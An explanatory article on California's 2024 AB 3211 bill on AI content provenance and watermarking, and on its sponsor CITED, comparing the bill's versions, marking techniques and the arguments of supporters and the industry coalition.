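# The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and AB 3211, the 2024 bill on AI content provenance and watermarking

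## CITED and the ways of marking digital content

AB 3211 was a 2024 California bill about where digital content comes from. It would have made AI companies mark the pictures, sound and video that their systems produce, and made large online platforms show those marks to users. Makers of cameras and other recording devices would have had to offer similar marks for real footage. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks authored the bill, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy project on technology and elections, sponsored it. The Assembly passed it 62–0 on 22 May 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024). OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft supported it after late amendments, but a coalition of industry associations still opposed it. The full Senate never voted on it. On 31 August, at Senator Gonzalez's request, the bill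 was moved to the inactive file, a list of dormant bills that are ready for the floor, according to CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024). Bills can return from that list, but the legislative year ended the same day.

### Who CITED are

California Common Cause, the state arm of the national pro-democracy group Common Cause, launched CITED on Election Day 2023. Its launch announcement, *Groundbreaking New Institute Launched to Combat Dangers of AI & Disinformation* (2023), used the name California "Institute" for Technology and Democracy, which later changed to "Initiative." Jonathan Mehta Stein, then California Common Cause's executive director, founded CITED, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jonathan Mehta Stein*. Drew Liebert, who also sat on the board of the state's privacy regulator, became its director, according to Common Cause's *Our People*.

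Stein said a state-level group was needed because Congress had failed to pass meaningful reforms, so states had to act. Sam Blakeslee, a Republican former state legislator on CITED's board, said Sacramento had no source of expertise on technology regulation that was both unbiased and independent of industry. CITED promised to provide that expertise, along with voter education and its own legislative proposals. These roles conflict somewhat, because a group that offers lawmakers impartial analysis and also campaigns for particular bills is an advocate, even if it takes no money or direction from the companies it wants to regulate.

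The timing had a lot to do with the 2024 elections. In late January, between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents got phone calls in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's primary, according to the April 2024 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). Rules on marking AI content were already taking shape elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act required AI providers to make their output detectable by machine, as far as technically feasible, but let them choose the techniques. The United States had only promises from companies. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI told the White House that they would develop watermarks or other provenance systems for AI-generated sound and images,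 but not text. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in its own *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), compared AB 3211 with both the EU rules and the companies' commitments.

CITED went into that year with four bills, which CITED's *Our Agenda* describes:

- AB 3211 (Wicks), on marking and labelling content, which CITED said it had modelled on the coming European rules.
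- AB 2655 (Berman), which would make social media platforms label election deepfakes, and ban the worst of them close to an election.
- AB 2839 (Pellerin), which would ban deepfakes that deceive voters about candidates or election officials in mailers, robocalls and television advertisements.
- SB 1228 (Padilla), which would make platforms ask their largest users for identifying information and label those who declined as "identity unverified".

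Gail Pellerin, the author of the deepfake advertising bill, had spoken at CITED's launch a few months before. To support the package, California Common Cause's *Bills to Address AI’s Threats to Elections Clear First Hurdles* pointed to a November 2023 Berkeley poll in which 84% of California voters were concerned about digital threats to elections and 73% thought the state government had a responsibility to act. The poll is good evidence that voters were worried, but weak evidence for any one of the four remedies, and weakest for AB 3211. The two deepfake bills dealt with election content, while AB 3211 covered AI-generated content on any subject, so it reached far more companies and far more ordinary pictures. Two bills from the package passed both houses that year, according to California Common Cause's *Groundbreaking Wins Address Unregulated AI’s Threat to Our Democracy*, and AB 3211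 was not among them.

CITED outlasted the bill, and its representatives were still testifying at legislative hearings in August 2026, according to the listing in CalMatters' *California Initiative for Technology & Democracy*.

### What it means to sponsor a bill

In California, a bill's sponsor is whoever "develops a measure and advocates its passage", according to the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*, and is usually an outside group. In Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator whose name is on the bill, whom California calls the author (Micheli, 2019). Official bill analyses in California sometimes list the sponsor under the heading "source". The analysis for a 2025 successor bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), lists CITED that way.

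LeBov and Micheli (2023), in *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, tell lobbyists to expect to research the problem, draft the language, find a legislator to carry the bill, negotiate with opponents and line up witnesses. They say bluntly that the bill becomes the sponsor's responsibility. Some legislators are open about this. KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* reports that Assemblyman Ken Cooley, asked about the complex wording of a climate bill he was carrying, said he was no energy expert.

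None of this is unusual. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, went through California bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found an outside sponsor on 40% of the bills introduced and on more than 60% of those that became law. The link between sponsorship and passage held up after Kroeger matched sponsored bills with otherwise similar unsponsored ones. (Matching can only handle differences that someone has measured, so part of the gap may still come from groups choosing bills that were likely to pass anyway.)

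CITED's position on AB 3211 therefore matters more than those of the fourteen other organisations on the June 2024 list of supporters. The bill's author, its sponsors and the Assembly privacy committee's staff reworked the bill when the committee replaced its entire text in April. The wording is therefore fair evidence of what CITED wanted, or at least of what it would accept.

### One photograph, four methods

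CITED's goals depended on techniques that are easy to confuse. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed four, taken from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington: watermarks, signed metadata, databases of known AI content, and detectors that examine content after it has been made. A single picture can illustrate all four. Suppose that on the morning of an election someone uses an image generator to make a photograph of a flooded polling station, though there was no flood, and posts it.

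A watermark is embedded in the picture itself. As the generator produces the picture, it shifts the intensity of certain pixels, too slightly for anyone to see, so that they correlate in a way an ordinary photograph's pixels would not. A program called a decoder can then check a picture for this pattern.

A toy version shows why size matters (real systems are more elaborate). Say the picture has a million pixels, and a secret key gives each one a plus or a minus at random. The generator brightens every plus pixel by one level out of 256 and darkens every minus pixel by one. The decoder adds up the brightness of the plus pixels and subtracts that of the minus pixels. In an unmarked picture the two sums roughly cancel. In a marked one they don't, and the expected excess, counted in standard deviations of what chance would give, is

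$$z = \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the nudge, $N$ the number of pixels and $\sigma$ the natural spread of brightness in the picture. With $\sigma = 50$, the full photograph scores 20, which chance will essentially never produce. Crop it to a quarter of its area and it scores 10, still unmistakable, provided the decoder can work out which part of the pattern it is looking at. A fragment 100 pixels square scores only 2, and about one unmarked fragment in 44 would do as well by luck.

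To get the score back up, the generator would have to change the pixels more, and at some point people would notice. The Assembly privacy committee made the same point about text with a deliberately silly example, a watermark made by using the word "banana" ten times. It would go unnoticed in a document of tens of thousands of words but be hard to miss in a hundred-word snippet.

A screenshot copies the pixels, so it can also copy a watermark embedded in them. Whether enough of the watermark survives depends on the scheme and on how much the image is rescaled and compressed. The Assembly privacy committee warned that screenshot tools, file compression and programs like Photoshop strip watermarks "relatively easily", but it did not distinguish marks in the pixels from information attached to the file. The warning about screenshots is much more clearly right for attached information.

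**Signed metadata.** Metadata travels with the file and leaves the pixels alone. Here the generator writes a short record saying which system made the picture and when. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the picture that comes out different if the picture changes, and signs the whole record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If it checks out, the holder of the secret key signed this record, and the record belongs to this exact picture. (It says nothing about whether the scene is real. A camera can sign a perfectly honest record of a staged event.)

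A screenshot doesn't carry over the signed record, even if the person taking it has no intention of removing it. The phone makes a new file from what is on the screen, and only the original file keeps the record. The effect of cropping depends on the software. Editing software that supports the standard can write a new signed record that mentions the crop, while other software may drop the record or leave one that no longer matches the picture.

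The standard usually meant is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that writes technical specifications for certifying the source and history of media. In June 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee named Adobe, Google and Microsoft among the companies behind it. OpenAI had announced that it would add C2PA metadata to images from ChatGPT and its DALL-E 3 model. Meta had said it would label images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when it could detect industry-standard signs of AI generation.

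Press coverage sometimes refers to "watermarks in the metadata", which confuses two techniques. A watermark is embedded in an image's pixels and may survive a screenshot, while metadata is stored alongside the pixels and does not. Google's SynthID is a watermark and C2PA is metadata, and a company can use both. The bill's wording did little to clarify the difference. Its early versions referred to watermarks almost throughout, while its last version called for "provenance data" from AI companies instead, a broader term for information about where content came from and how it changed.

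**Fingerprinting** leaves the photograph unchanged. The generator computes a value, the fingerprint, from the finished picture and stores it in a database with a note of where the picture came from. When the flooded polling station turns up in somebody's feed, a checker computes the value again and looks it up. The fingerprint has to come out nearly the same for pictures that look nearly the same, so an ordinary cryptographic hash, which changes if one pixel is altered, would be useless. AB 3211's definition allowed for near matches by covering "identical or similar" content.

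A screenshot looks like the original, so a fingerprint of this kind will usually still match. A tight crop is harder to match, since what is left may not resemble the whole. The checker can loosen the matching to catch more crops, but this also produces more false matches with unrelated pictures that look similar. The database must also contain the picture, so searching one company's records will not find an image that another company's system made.

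**Detectors.** A detector is a machine-learning model trained to recognize subtle regularities in AI-generated pictures. It estimates how likely it is that the polling station photograph is AI-generated. Unlike watermarks, signed records and fingerprints, it does not need cooperation from whoever runs the generator. It also does not depend on a mark that a screenshot could remove, although compression can weaken the traces it relies on.

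In April 2024 the Assembly privacy committee wrote that nobody could yet build a tool that identified AI-generated content perfectly, and even a small error rate does damage on a large platform. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time, on both real and generated photographs, and one in every hundred photographs on a platform is generated. Out of 10,000 photographs, it will correctly flag 95 of the 100 generated ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so about five in every six photographs it flags are real.

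### What a missing mark shows

If a checker finds neither a watermark nor a signed record in the polling station picture, the generator may never have added them. A screenshot may have dropped the record and compression may have degraded the watermark, or somebody may have removed both on purpose. The picture may also be a real photograph, since a great many cameras don't mark their images. A missing mark is therefore very little evidence either way on its own. AB 3211 would have required platforms to label such content as having "unknown provenance", which is about as much as anyone could conclude from a missing mark.

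The Assembly privacy committee described the bill as a three-step plan to label everything AI makes as fake, label everything cameras record as real, and have platforms show the labels. If the first two steps were complete, a picture without a label would be suspicious. But the bill let users choose whether their cameras labeled photographs, so many real photographs would have had no label even with perfect compliance.

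Finding a mark is more informative, but not conclusive. The committee pointed out that someone can run a genuine photograph through a generator and get it back unaltered except for a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. Anyone embarrassed by the photograph could use this to discredit it. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already coined the term "liar's dividend" for the wider problem that real evidence becomes easier to dismiss as fake once people know how easy fakes are to make.

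## What AB 3211 would have required and how it was narrowed

AB 3211 went through seven versions in just over six months. Wicks introduced it on 16 February 2024 as a placeholder that made small edits to a law on website privacy policies, and replaced that text with the real proposal on 21 March. Three later versions, all reproduced by CalMatters, are worth comparing. The Assembly passed the spring version of 18 April. The version of 24 June followed the bill's first Senate hearing. The full Senate would have voted on the last version, of 23 August.

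All three versions of the bill had the same basic plan. AI companies would mark what their systems made, device makers would let people mark real recordings, and large platforms would show users the marks. The amendments changed how durable the marks had to be, how hard platforms had to look for unmarked AI content, and how much a violation could cost.

### What the last version required

The 23 August text applied to anyone who creates or substantially modifies a generative AI system and offers it to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. It covered only systems that can produce content a reasonable person would mistake for real people, objects, places or events. Because this test applied to the system rather than to each picture, a company whose generator could make convincing photographs would have had to mark its cartoons too.

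The mark had to identify the content as synthetic and name the company. Where the technique allowed, it also had to give the time and date of marking and identify which parts were synthetic. Companies had to give the public a tool for reading marks, their own or somebody else's, but could limit access to the decoder for security. The Assembly privacy committee had explained in April that someone with a decoder can make a picture's mark unreadable by altering the picture slightly, checking whether the decoder still recognizes it, and repeating until it doesn't.

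Before releasing a new marking method, a company would have had to test whether people could remove the marks or use its systems to put false marks on content from elsewhere. It would have had to send the full results to the California Department of Technology within 90 days. Universities could have asked for a summary or report, though a late amendment would have let companies refuse if sharing it would weaken their marks.

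The bill also would have banned software whose primary purpose was to remove provenance data in a way likely to deceive people. The March version would have banned any tool that could remove watermarks. Read literally, that included Photoshop and ordinary screenshot tools.

Makers of recording devices had to give users of new devices the option of adding provenance data that was difficult to remove. The device had to explain the settings at first use and show an indicator whenever it was adding the data. Personal information, including location, had to stay out by default. The option had to work in third-party recording apps as well, and manufacturers had to offer updates for older devices bought in California if this was technically feasible and secure. (The last version never defined "recording device". The April version had named cameras, phones and voice recorders.)

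The platform rules covered social media, video-sharing and messaging platforms, advertising networks and standalone search engines above a certain size. They would have had to label any machine-readable provenance data they detected in synthetic content, and let users tap the label for details. If content had no provenance data, or the platform couldn't read it, the label would have had to state that the provenance was unknown. Platforms would also have had to attach their own record, with the platform's name and the date and time, to whatever users published. For recorded music, a visual label with the artist, track and rights holder would have been enough. Services that mainly offer professionally made films, television or games were exempt.

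The August version's display rule required platforms to show provenance data found in synthetic content, whereas the June version had required labels for real content as well. A photographer who turned on the camera's marking would have avoided the "unknown provenance" label, but the bill did not clearly require the platform to tell viewers that a camera had taken the picture. That weakens the case for the second part of the plan, since marks on real photographs are much less useful if viewers never see them.

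### The three versions compared

| | 18 April | 24 June | 23 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on AI content | "Maximally indelible" watermark | The same, plus a searchable database of fingerprints for realistic content | Provenance data "difficult to remove or disassociate", using a watermark, metadata or a fingerprint |
| Types of content | Images, video, audio, text | Images, video, audio, text | Images, video, audio |
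| Marks on real recordings | Two watermarks, one on by default | One optional watermark | Optional provenance data |
| Unmarked content on platforms | Detect and label AI content; ask every uploader | Detect and label AI content; ask uploaders of unmarked content; label the rest "unknown provenance" | Label "unknown provenance" |
| Size of platforms covered | 1 million California users in a year | 1 million California users in a year | 2 million unique monthly California users |
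| Chatbots | Disclose and get consent | Disclose and get consent | No rule |
| Annual reports | Audited risk reports from AI companies and platforms | Audited risk reports from AI companies and platforms | Unaudited transparency reports from platforms |
| Start | February 2025 to January 2026, in stages | 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue, whichever is greater | $500,000 if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise $50,000 | $100,000 if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise $25,000 |

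Most of the loosening came in August. According to the Senate's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, the amendments of 22 August "substantially narrowed and restructured the bill". The June amendments loosened some requirements and tightened others. The version of 10 June gave companies 96 hours instead of 24 to report flaws in their marking, and required them to report only material flaws. It also added the fingerprint database and the "unknown provenance" label, and deleted an exemption for older AI systems. That exemption, in the April version, would have let a company keep offering an older system without watermarks if it published either a decoder that an independent auditor found at least 99% accurate or research showing that the system couldn't make anything deceptive.

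The later start date was a concession to doubts about whether companies could comply. The Senate Judiciary Committee said Wicks had agreed to the delay to give the technology time to advance and lawmakers a chance to adjust the rules the following year.

### From "maximally indelible" to "difficult to remove"

The April and June versions defined a maximally indelible watermark as one designed to resist removal as well as the latest techniques and industry standards allowed. The August version would have let companies weigh durability against the accuracy of the provenance data, the quality of the content and accepted industry standards, so a company could have rejected a more durable watermark because it visibly degraded images.

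The choice of technique mattered at least as much. A company could now use metadata or a fingerprint instead of a watermark, which allowed C2PA's signed records. But a screenshot doesn't copy such a record, so metadata alone might not have counted as "difficult to remove or disassociate". The words "or disassociate", added only on 23 August, suggest this because a screenshot separates a picture from its record without anyone removing anything. A company could have answered that it followed industry standards, or that it kept fingerprints so that a checker could match the screenshot to the original record.

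It isn't clear who would have decided what "difficult" meant. The June version required the Department of Technology to write regulations within 90 days and allowed it to adopt particular technical standards. The August version dropped the regulations, so the meaning would presumably have depended on industry practice until the department penalized someone.

The August version also removed text from the definition of synthetic content and replaced "academic dishonesty" with "defamation" in its list of harms. The definition still began with "information, including" before listing images, video and audio, so a lawyer could have argued that it covered text. That argument would probably have failed, because the drafters had struck the word "text" from several definitions.

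The August amendments also removed the rules for chatbots. Those rules would have required a chatbot to disclose that it generated synthetic content and get the user's consent before starting a conversation. The notice would have had to stay on the screen throughout a text chat and be spoken at the beginning and end of a phone call.

### What platforms no longer had to look for

The March version had the most ambitious rules for platforms. It listed ways for them to detect AI-written text, such as checking whether a user's typing rhythm looked automated, and directed them to consider an account's age and how often its owner logged in. Platforms would also have had to disable the account of anyone they caught posting realistic AI content without disclosing it. The Assembly privacy committee proposed removing that rule because it raised "substantial First Amendment concerns", and the April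 version left it out.

The June version would have required platforms to use state-of-the-art techniques to find AI content that had lost its watermark or never had one. Platforms would also have had to look for deceptive AI-written text. The August version dropped both requirements and only required platforms to read existing provenance data, using technically feasible methods.

The size threshold more than doubled in effect, because the unit changed along with the number. The June version set it at 1 million California users over the preceding 12 months, while the August version set it at 2 million unique monthly users. A site that 2 million Californians each visited once a year, spread evenly over the months, would have twice the users required by the June threshold but only about 167,000 a month, a twelfth of the August threshold.

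The June version required AI companies and platforms to assess the harms of synthetic content, including election disinformation and sexual images made without consent, and to have independent auditors check the assessment. Under the August version, platforms still had to report each year, but only on how they had moderated deceptive synthetic content, and AI companies no longer had to report.

### Open-source systems

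The March version would have prohibited companies from distributing any generative AI system if other people could remove its watermarking. This would have come close to banning open-source AI systems, whose code and parameters anyone can download and change, because someone who can edit the code can usually delete the step that adds the watermark.

The Assembly privacy committee's staff recommended striking the rule. They expected it to put California's AI industry at a severe disadvantage, and compared the open-source models Llama 2, from the Californian company Meta, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI. They thought the rule would probably make Llama 2 uncompetitive. Their comparison is incomplete, because the rule would have applied to Mistral's model in California too, though Mistral could probably have carried on as before everywhere else. The staff's argument about small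 businesses seems stronger. Training a system from scratch is very expensive, so many of them start from an open-source one, and a ban would have hurt companies that had nothing to do with deepfakes. The staff also thought the question of whether to permit open-source AI was still too contentious to settle in this bill.

The ban was gone by 18 April, but the bill still had a narrower rule for hosting platforms, the websites that offer AI systems for download. In the April and June versions, these sites could not offer a system that didn't place maximally indelible watermarks in its output. A site could presumably have hosted an open-source generator that added watermarks as supplied, even if a user might later switch them off, but it could not have hosted a copy with the watermarking already removed. Developers of downloadable systems also had to test whether users could disable the watermarking,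 but the bill didn't explicitly require them to withhold a system that failed the test.

The August version extended the rule to sites that let people use a system online, and weakened it. A site could offer a system only if the system allowed its developer, "to the greatest extent possible", to apply provenance data. This seems to require only that marking be possible, while the June version required the system to do it. On this reading, a site could have hosted a generator that left its output unmarked, as long as the developer had the means to add marks. The developer would still have had a separate duty to mark the output, so the change mainly eased the requirement on the host.

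### The penalties

The spring version allowed a penalty of up to $1 million or 5% of the violator's global annual revenue, whichever was greater. The percentage set the maximum for companies with revenue above $20 million, and a start-up earning less could have faced the full $1 million. The Assembly privacy committee calculated that Meta, which had revenue of $134 billion in 2023, could have faced a penalty of $6.7 billion for a single violation. The committee suggested a more proportionate maximum, but the 10 June version still contained the formula.

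The Senate Judiciary Committee called the penalties "extremely excessive", and Wicks agreed to fixed caps. From 24 June the maximum was $500,000 for an intentional or grossly negligent violation and $50,000 for any other. On 23 August these fell to $100,000 (about 24 seconds of Meta's revenue at its 2023 rate) and $25,000.

The final penalties applied to each violation, and no version of the bill defined a violation, so they may not have been as trivial as that comparison suggests. If every post without the required label was a separate violation, 67,000 intentional failures would have brought the maximum back to $6.7 billion, and a large platform could reach that number quickly. If a faulty labeling system counted as one violation however many posts it missed, the $100,000 penalty would hardly have mattered to Meta. Without a definition, the Department of Technology would have had considerable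 discretion over how to count violations.

### An unmarked image under the June and August texts

Suppose someone makes the picture of the flooded polling station with an open-source generator on a home computer, with the marking switched off, and posts it to a social network with 3 million monthly users in California. Both versions of the bill cover a platform of that size.

Under the June text, the platform first looks for provenance data and finds none. It must then ask the uploader whether the picture is synthetic, and warn that posting undisclosed AI content may break its rules. The uploader lies. The platform must also use state-of-the-art detection, and what happens next depends on how well that works:

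- If the detector recognizes the picture as AI-generated, the platform labels it synthetic. It also stores a fingerprint of the picture in a database that other platforms can search, so they have a chance of catching copies.
- If the detector misses it, the platform labels it "unknown provenance".

Under the August text, a platform would have had to check a picture for provenance data and, if it found none, label the picture "unknown provenance". It would also have had to add its own name, the date and time, and the words "unknown creation process". It would not have had to question the uploader, run a detector or share a fingerprint.

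Neither version penalizes the uploader for posting the picture. The generator's developer has a duty to mark its output, but if the generator added marks at release, the person who switched them off on a home computer has probably broken no rule in either version. If a neighbor takes a photograph that morning showing the same polling station dry, using an old phone that doesn't mark its pictures, then under the August text the real photograph gets the same labels as the fake.

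## CITED's argument and the objections to it

CITED argued for the bill in letters to the legislature, making five main claims. Official analyses quoted much the same passages from these letters from April to August, although the bill changed a great deal during that time. Most of the objections came from the industry coalition of TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice. Others came from Oakland Privacy, a privacy advocacy group, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center.

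### 1. People can no longer tell real content from fake

CITED wrote that people are "increasingly unable to tell the difference" between human-made and AI-generated content, according to an Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis that CalMatters reproduces. CITED argued that trust in online information would keep eroding without tools to help people tell them apart.

The Assembly privacy committee gave examples of harm from fakes. In Hong Kong, a company lost $25.6 million after scammers staged a video call on which everyone except the victim was fake. A Southern California school superintendent identified sixteen eighth-graders as victims of manipulated images. These cases show that convincing fakes do harm, but not how often people fall for them. The evidence on elections was weaker. The committee wrote that fake audio had "influenced" Slovakia's 2023 election, but the news report it quoted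 said only that the recordings went viral and the candidate then lost. The committee also conceded that nobody knew how many people had skipped voting because of the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire.

The committee's staff wrote in April 2024 that realistic false content "threatens to flood" large platforms, and in an April 2026 analysis of a later bill that it "has flooded" them.

The coalition disputed little of this. It objected that the bill went far beyond deception and treated all AI content, including art and satire, as "inherently bad or risky". It wanted lawmakers to target misuse instead.

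Oakland Privacy, which has no AI products to protect, made a similar point. Its position in April was "support if amended", but by the June hearing it opposed the bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it urged Wicks to focus on particularly troublesome content and use more technology-neutral language. The August text was more neutral because it let companies choose between techniques, but the Senate still listed Oakland Privacy as an opponent on 25 August.

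In *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, Ball criticized the 24 June version. Ball agreed that deceptive deepfakes were a legitimate problem, but pointed out that the bill would cover a graduate student's small model for predicting DNA sequences. Watermarking that model's output could mean altering the genome of an organism a lab was designing.

The August text no longer applied to the DNA example, because it covered only systems that can produce realistic content. It only partly answered the wider objection, because it still covered some cartoons, and people's difficulty in spotting fakes is not a reason to mark cartoons.

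### 2. Marking content at the source works better than detecting it later

CITED wanted AI companies to mark content when their systems generated it, so that users and platforms could trace it. The Assembly privacy committee's staff went further, writing that because detectors were imperfect, there was "no real alternative" to labeling everything. But the weakness of detectors doesn't make marks reliable, and the coalition criticized the marks themselves.

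Text was the easiest target. In TechNet's *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), written against the April version, the coalition said that "there isn't a program that can watermark text". On 14 May Google announced that its SynthID system could now do so. In its letter of 11 June, TechNet's *AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), the coalition said instead that text watermarking was "still in its infancy" and the requirement "nearly impossible" to meet. (Further down, the same letter still said that platforms "cannot watermark text content".)

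Google's announcement disproved the claim that no such program existed, but it didn't show that marks in text would survive ordinary use. Suppose, as a toy example, that a secret key sorts all words into two halves at random, and the generator takes 70% of its words from one half, where ordinary writing would take 50%. In a 200-word passage, a decoder finds about 140 favored words when chance would give 100. That excess of 5.7 standard deviations is very strong evidence of a watermark. A 20-word post has about 14 favored words when chance would give 10, and one unmarked post in 17 would score at least that high by chance. If someone rewrites half of the 200-word passage, the count falls to about 120, and nearly 3 in 1,000 unmarked passages of that length would score at least that high.

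Ball noted that users could easily do this by accident, since they don't know which words carry the mark. The August amendments effectively settled the dispute by removing text from the types of content the bill covered.

The coalition's better evidence concerned images. Its spring and June letters cited University of Maryland researchers who had attacked the watermarking methods then available. By the coalition's account, they broke every method and also put false marks on images. The result is serious, but it dates from the early years of the technology and describes what experts could do when they tried. It doesn't establish how many ordinary users would go to the trouble, or how later methods would perform. The coalition concluded that marks help "good faith actors act virtuously" but have limits against anyone else.

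According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Wicks replied that no system was perfect, but that robust watermarks would make deception "far more difficult" when combined with behavioral analysis, testing and required disclosures. This was a reasonable defense of the June bill. It fits the August version less well, because that version no longer required platforms to look for unmarked AI content or question the people who uploaded it.

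Whether imperfect marks help also depends on how viewers interpret a picture without one. In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 pictures, 900 are real, 80 are AI pictures shared honestly, and 20 are AI pictures meant to deceive. If the honest users leave their marks on and every deceiver removes them, 920 pictures have no AI mark and 20 of those are deceptive. That is 1 in 46, slightly worse than the 1 in 50 for the whole feed, so viewers would be wrong to trust a picture more because it had no AI mark. If half the deceivers leave the marks on, the figure improves to 1 in 91, and the marks do some good.

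Ball had this danger in mind when warning of a "false sense of security". Ball also predicted that a fake with its mark removed would be labeled authentic, but the June text called for the label "unknown provenance" if the platform's detector missed the fake. To pass the picture off as authentic, the deceiver would have had to forge a camera's mark or misuse the signing tool that the bill required platforms to offer for human-made content.

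### 3. Real content needs marks too

CITED wanted separate marks for real and AI-generated content. If a photographer can show a signed record from the camera, it is harder for a politician to dismiss an embarrassing photograph as fake.

The coalition doubted that manufacturers could do this. In its last letter, TechNet's *AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), dated 26 August, it said that only a handful of devices on the market had the feature and that it was unclear whether any video cameras did. But in April, McCormack (2024), in *Statement from Digimarc CEO, Riley McCormack*, had told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that the tools had been in wide use for years and that companies could add them through ordinary software updates within months. Both sides had a financial interest, since Digimarc sells watermarking technology and stood to gain from the bill, while the coalition's members stood to pay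 for it.

Both may have been right about different devices. Phones get software updates regularly, whereas a cheap voice recorder may never get one. The August text exempted older devices where an update wasn't feasible or secure, but not new ones. Since the bill didn't define "recording device", Ball wondered whether the term covered video doorbells and even fMRI machines.

The coalition suggested requiring each manufacturer to offer at least one product with the feature. This would be enough for a photojournalist who needs to prove that a picture is real, since they could choose a camera that has it. But it would do little for viewers, who could still infer almost nothing from a missing mark.

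The coalition also objected on privacy grounds, but some of its complaints were out of date. In its floor alert against the text of 18 April, it criticised provisions on monitoring users' typing, matching users to SIM cards and giving independent researchers access to company data. None of these provisions was in the amended text that the privacy committee had published for that version.

Its objection to the tool for signing human-made content was stronger. The bill required that users be able to sign without revealing who they were. But a signature proves very little if anyone can sign anonymously, and users lose their privacy if the platform has to check an identity document first. The August version dropped the tool and kept personal information out of camera marks by default, which largely answered the objection.

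### 4. Labels let people judge for themselves

CITED said that labels would give people "a tool to make their own judgement" about what to trust. Supporters including the union SEIU California went further in a joint letter, saying that labels would make clear "which content is fake and which is real". Labels can't do that, because they can only show how a picture was made. A real photograph can have a false caption, and an AI-generated diagram can be accurate.

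Labels help only if platforms can read the marks. The coalition said that a platform could mark content from its own AI tools, but that reliably detecting content from another company's tools was "currently technically infeasible". This was a strong objection to the June text, but the August amendments had removed the duty to detect unmarked AI content. The Senate's floor analysis of 27 August, which CalMatters reproduces, still quoted the coalition's earlier statement as the argument against the bill.

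Part of the problem remained because the August text let AI companies restrict access to their decoders. Anyone can read a record that follows an open standard such as C2PA, but a platform might have been unable to read a competitor's watermark. By then TechNet and its partners had also shifted their argument. In their August letter, they objected to scanning every upload and attaching a record to it, which they thought might be "close to technically feasible" for images but not yet for video or audio.

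Later bills suggest that both sides remained worried. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association again called the technology immature when they opposed a follow-up bill, AB 853. The California Assembly's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026) described a proposal to stop platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from content that users download.

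The coalition warned of label fatigue, in which people would start to ignore labels if they saw them everywhere. Its letters offered no evidence for this, but the August text made the worry more plausible. In the earlier example of a feed of 1,000 pictures, if 100 of the 900 real ones have marks from a camera and the deceivers remove their marks, the platform must label 820 pictures "unknown provenance", and 800 of them are real. A viewer who took the label as a warning would suspect 40 real pictures for every deceptive one. The coalition seems to have noticed the change, since in June it worried about marks on "all AI-generated content" and in August about marks on all content, "whether AI-generated or not".

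Ball made a related complaint about the consent rule for chatbots, comparing it to the cookie notices on European websites. The August version of the bill dropped the rule.

The Assembly Judiciary Committee supported the bill's aims but doubted that a watermark would convince someone who wanted to believe a fake. It cited a 2019 survey in which 23% of Americans said they believed, at least somewhat, that the September 11 attacks were an "inside job". The survey shows how stubborn some beliefs are, but it didn't test labels, and most people who come across a fake picture aren't already committed to believing it. CITED claimed only that labels would inform people's judgment, which can be true even if some people ignore them.

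**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so a law that forces companies to add labels needs a justification. The Assembly Judiciary Committee applied a test from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case on commercial speech. The government must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly and materially advance that interest and be narrowly tailored. The committee concluded that the April version of the bill appeared to pass.

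The committee's reasoning on the last two parts was fairly thin. It said that a watermark would give the public a clear signal about the "veracity" of content, but a watermark shows only origin, and a few paragraphs later the committee doubted that watermarks would change minds. It also called watermarking "relatively simple and easy", which the coalition disputed. The August text was narrower and probably easier to defend on tailoring, but it still required platforms to label a great many real photographs "unknown provenance".

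The committee was less sure about Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It thought the bill might survive because platforms would be liable for their own failure to label content, but it warned that courts interpret Section 230 broadly. The August amendments didn't change this legal risk.

### 5. California should act because Congress has not

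CITED repeated Stein's point about Congress and added that California, as the home of Silicon Valley, could "drive nationwide change". It said European regulators who had worked on the AI Act helped shape the bill.

The coalition wanted federal standards to come first. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required the Commerce Department to identify standards and techniques for tracing and labeling content, and the coalition asked California to let that work go ahead. In the meantime, it preferred simpler rules requiring companies to disclose when people were dealing with AI content.

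There is a good argument for common technical standards: if every state required a different kind of mark, companies would have to support all of them, and platforms would have more trouble reading any of them. But the executive order only asked for guidance, which wouldn't have required any company to mark anything. Waiting for that guidance was also risky, because a new president could revoke the order, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

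California could have used federal work without waiting for a federal law. The August text tied marks to widely adopted industry standards and would have required companies to follow guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, when testing the marks. These provisions address the objection about incompatible standards fairly well, but not the objection that the standards weren't ready, although companies would have had until July 2026 to comply.

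### The coalition's last letter

By 26 August the coalition acknowledged "significant progress". Its letter no longer mentioned text, identity checks, the penalties or the Maryland study. Watermarks could still be broken, but the bill no longer required companies to make them as hard to remove as possible, so the study was less damaging to it. The same change dealt with Ball's complaint that "maximally indelible" was a constantly changing standard.

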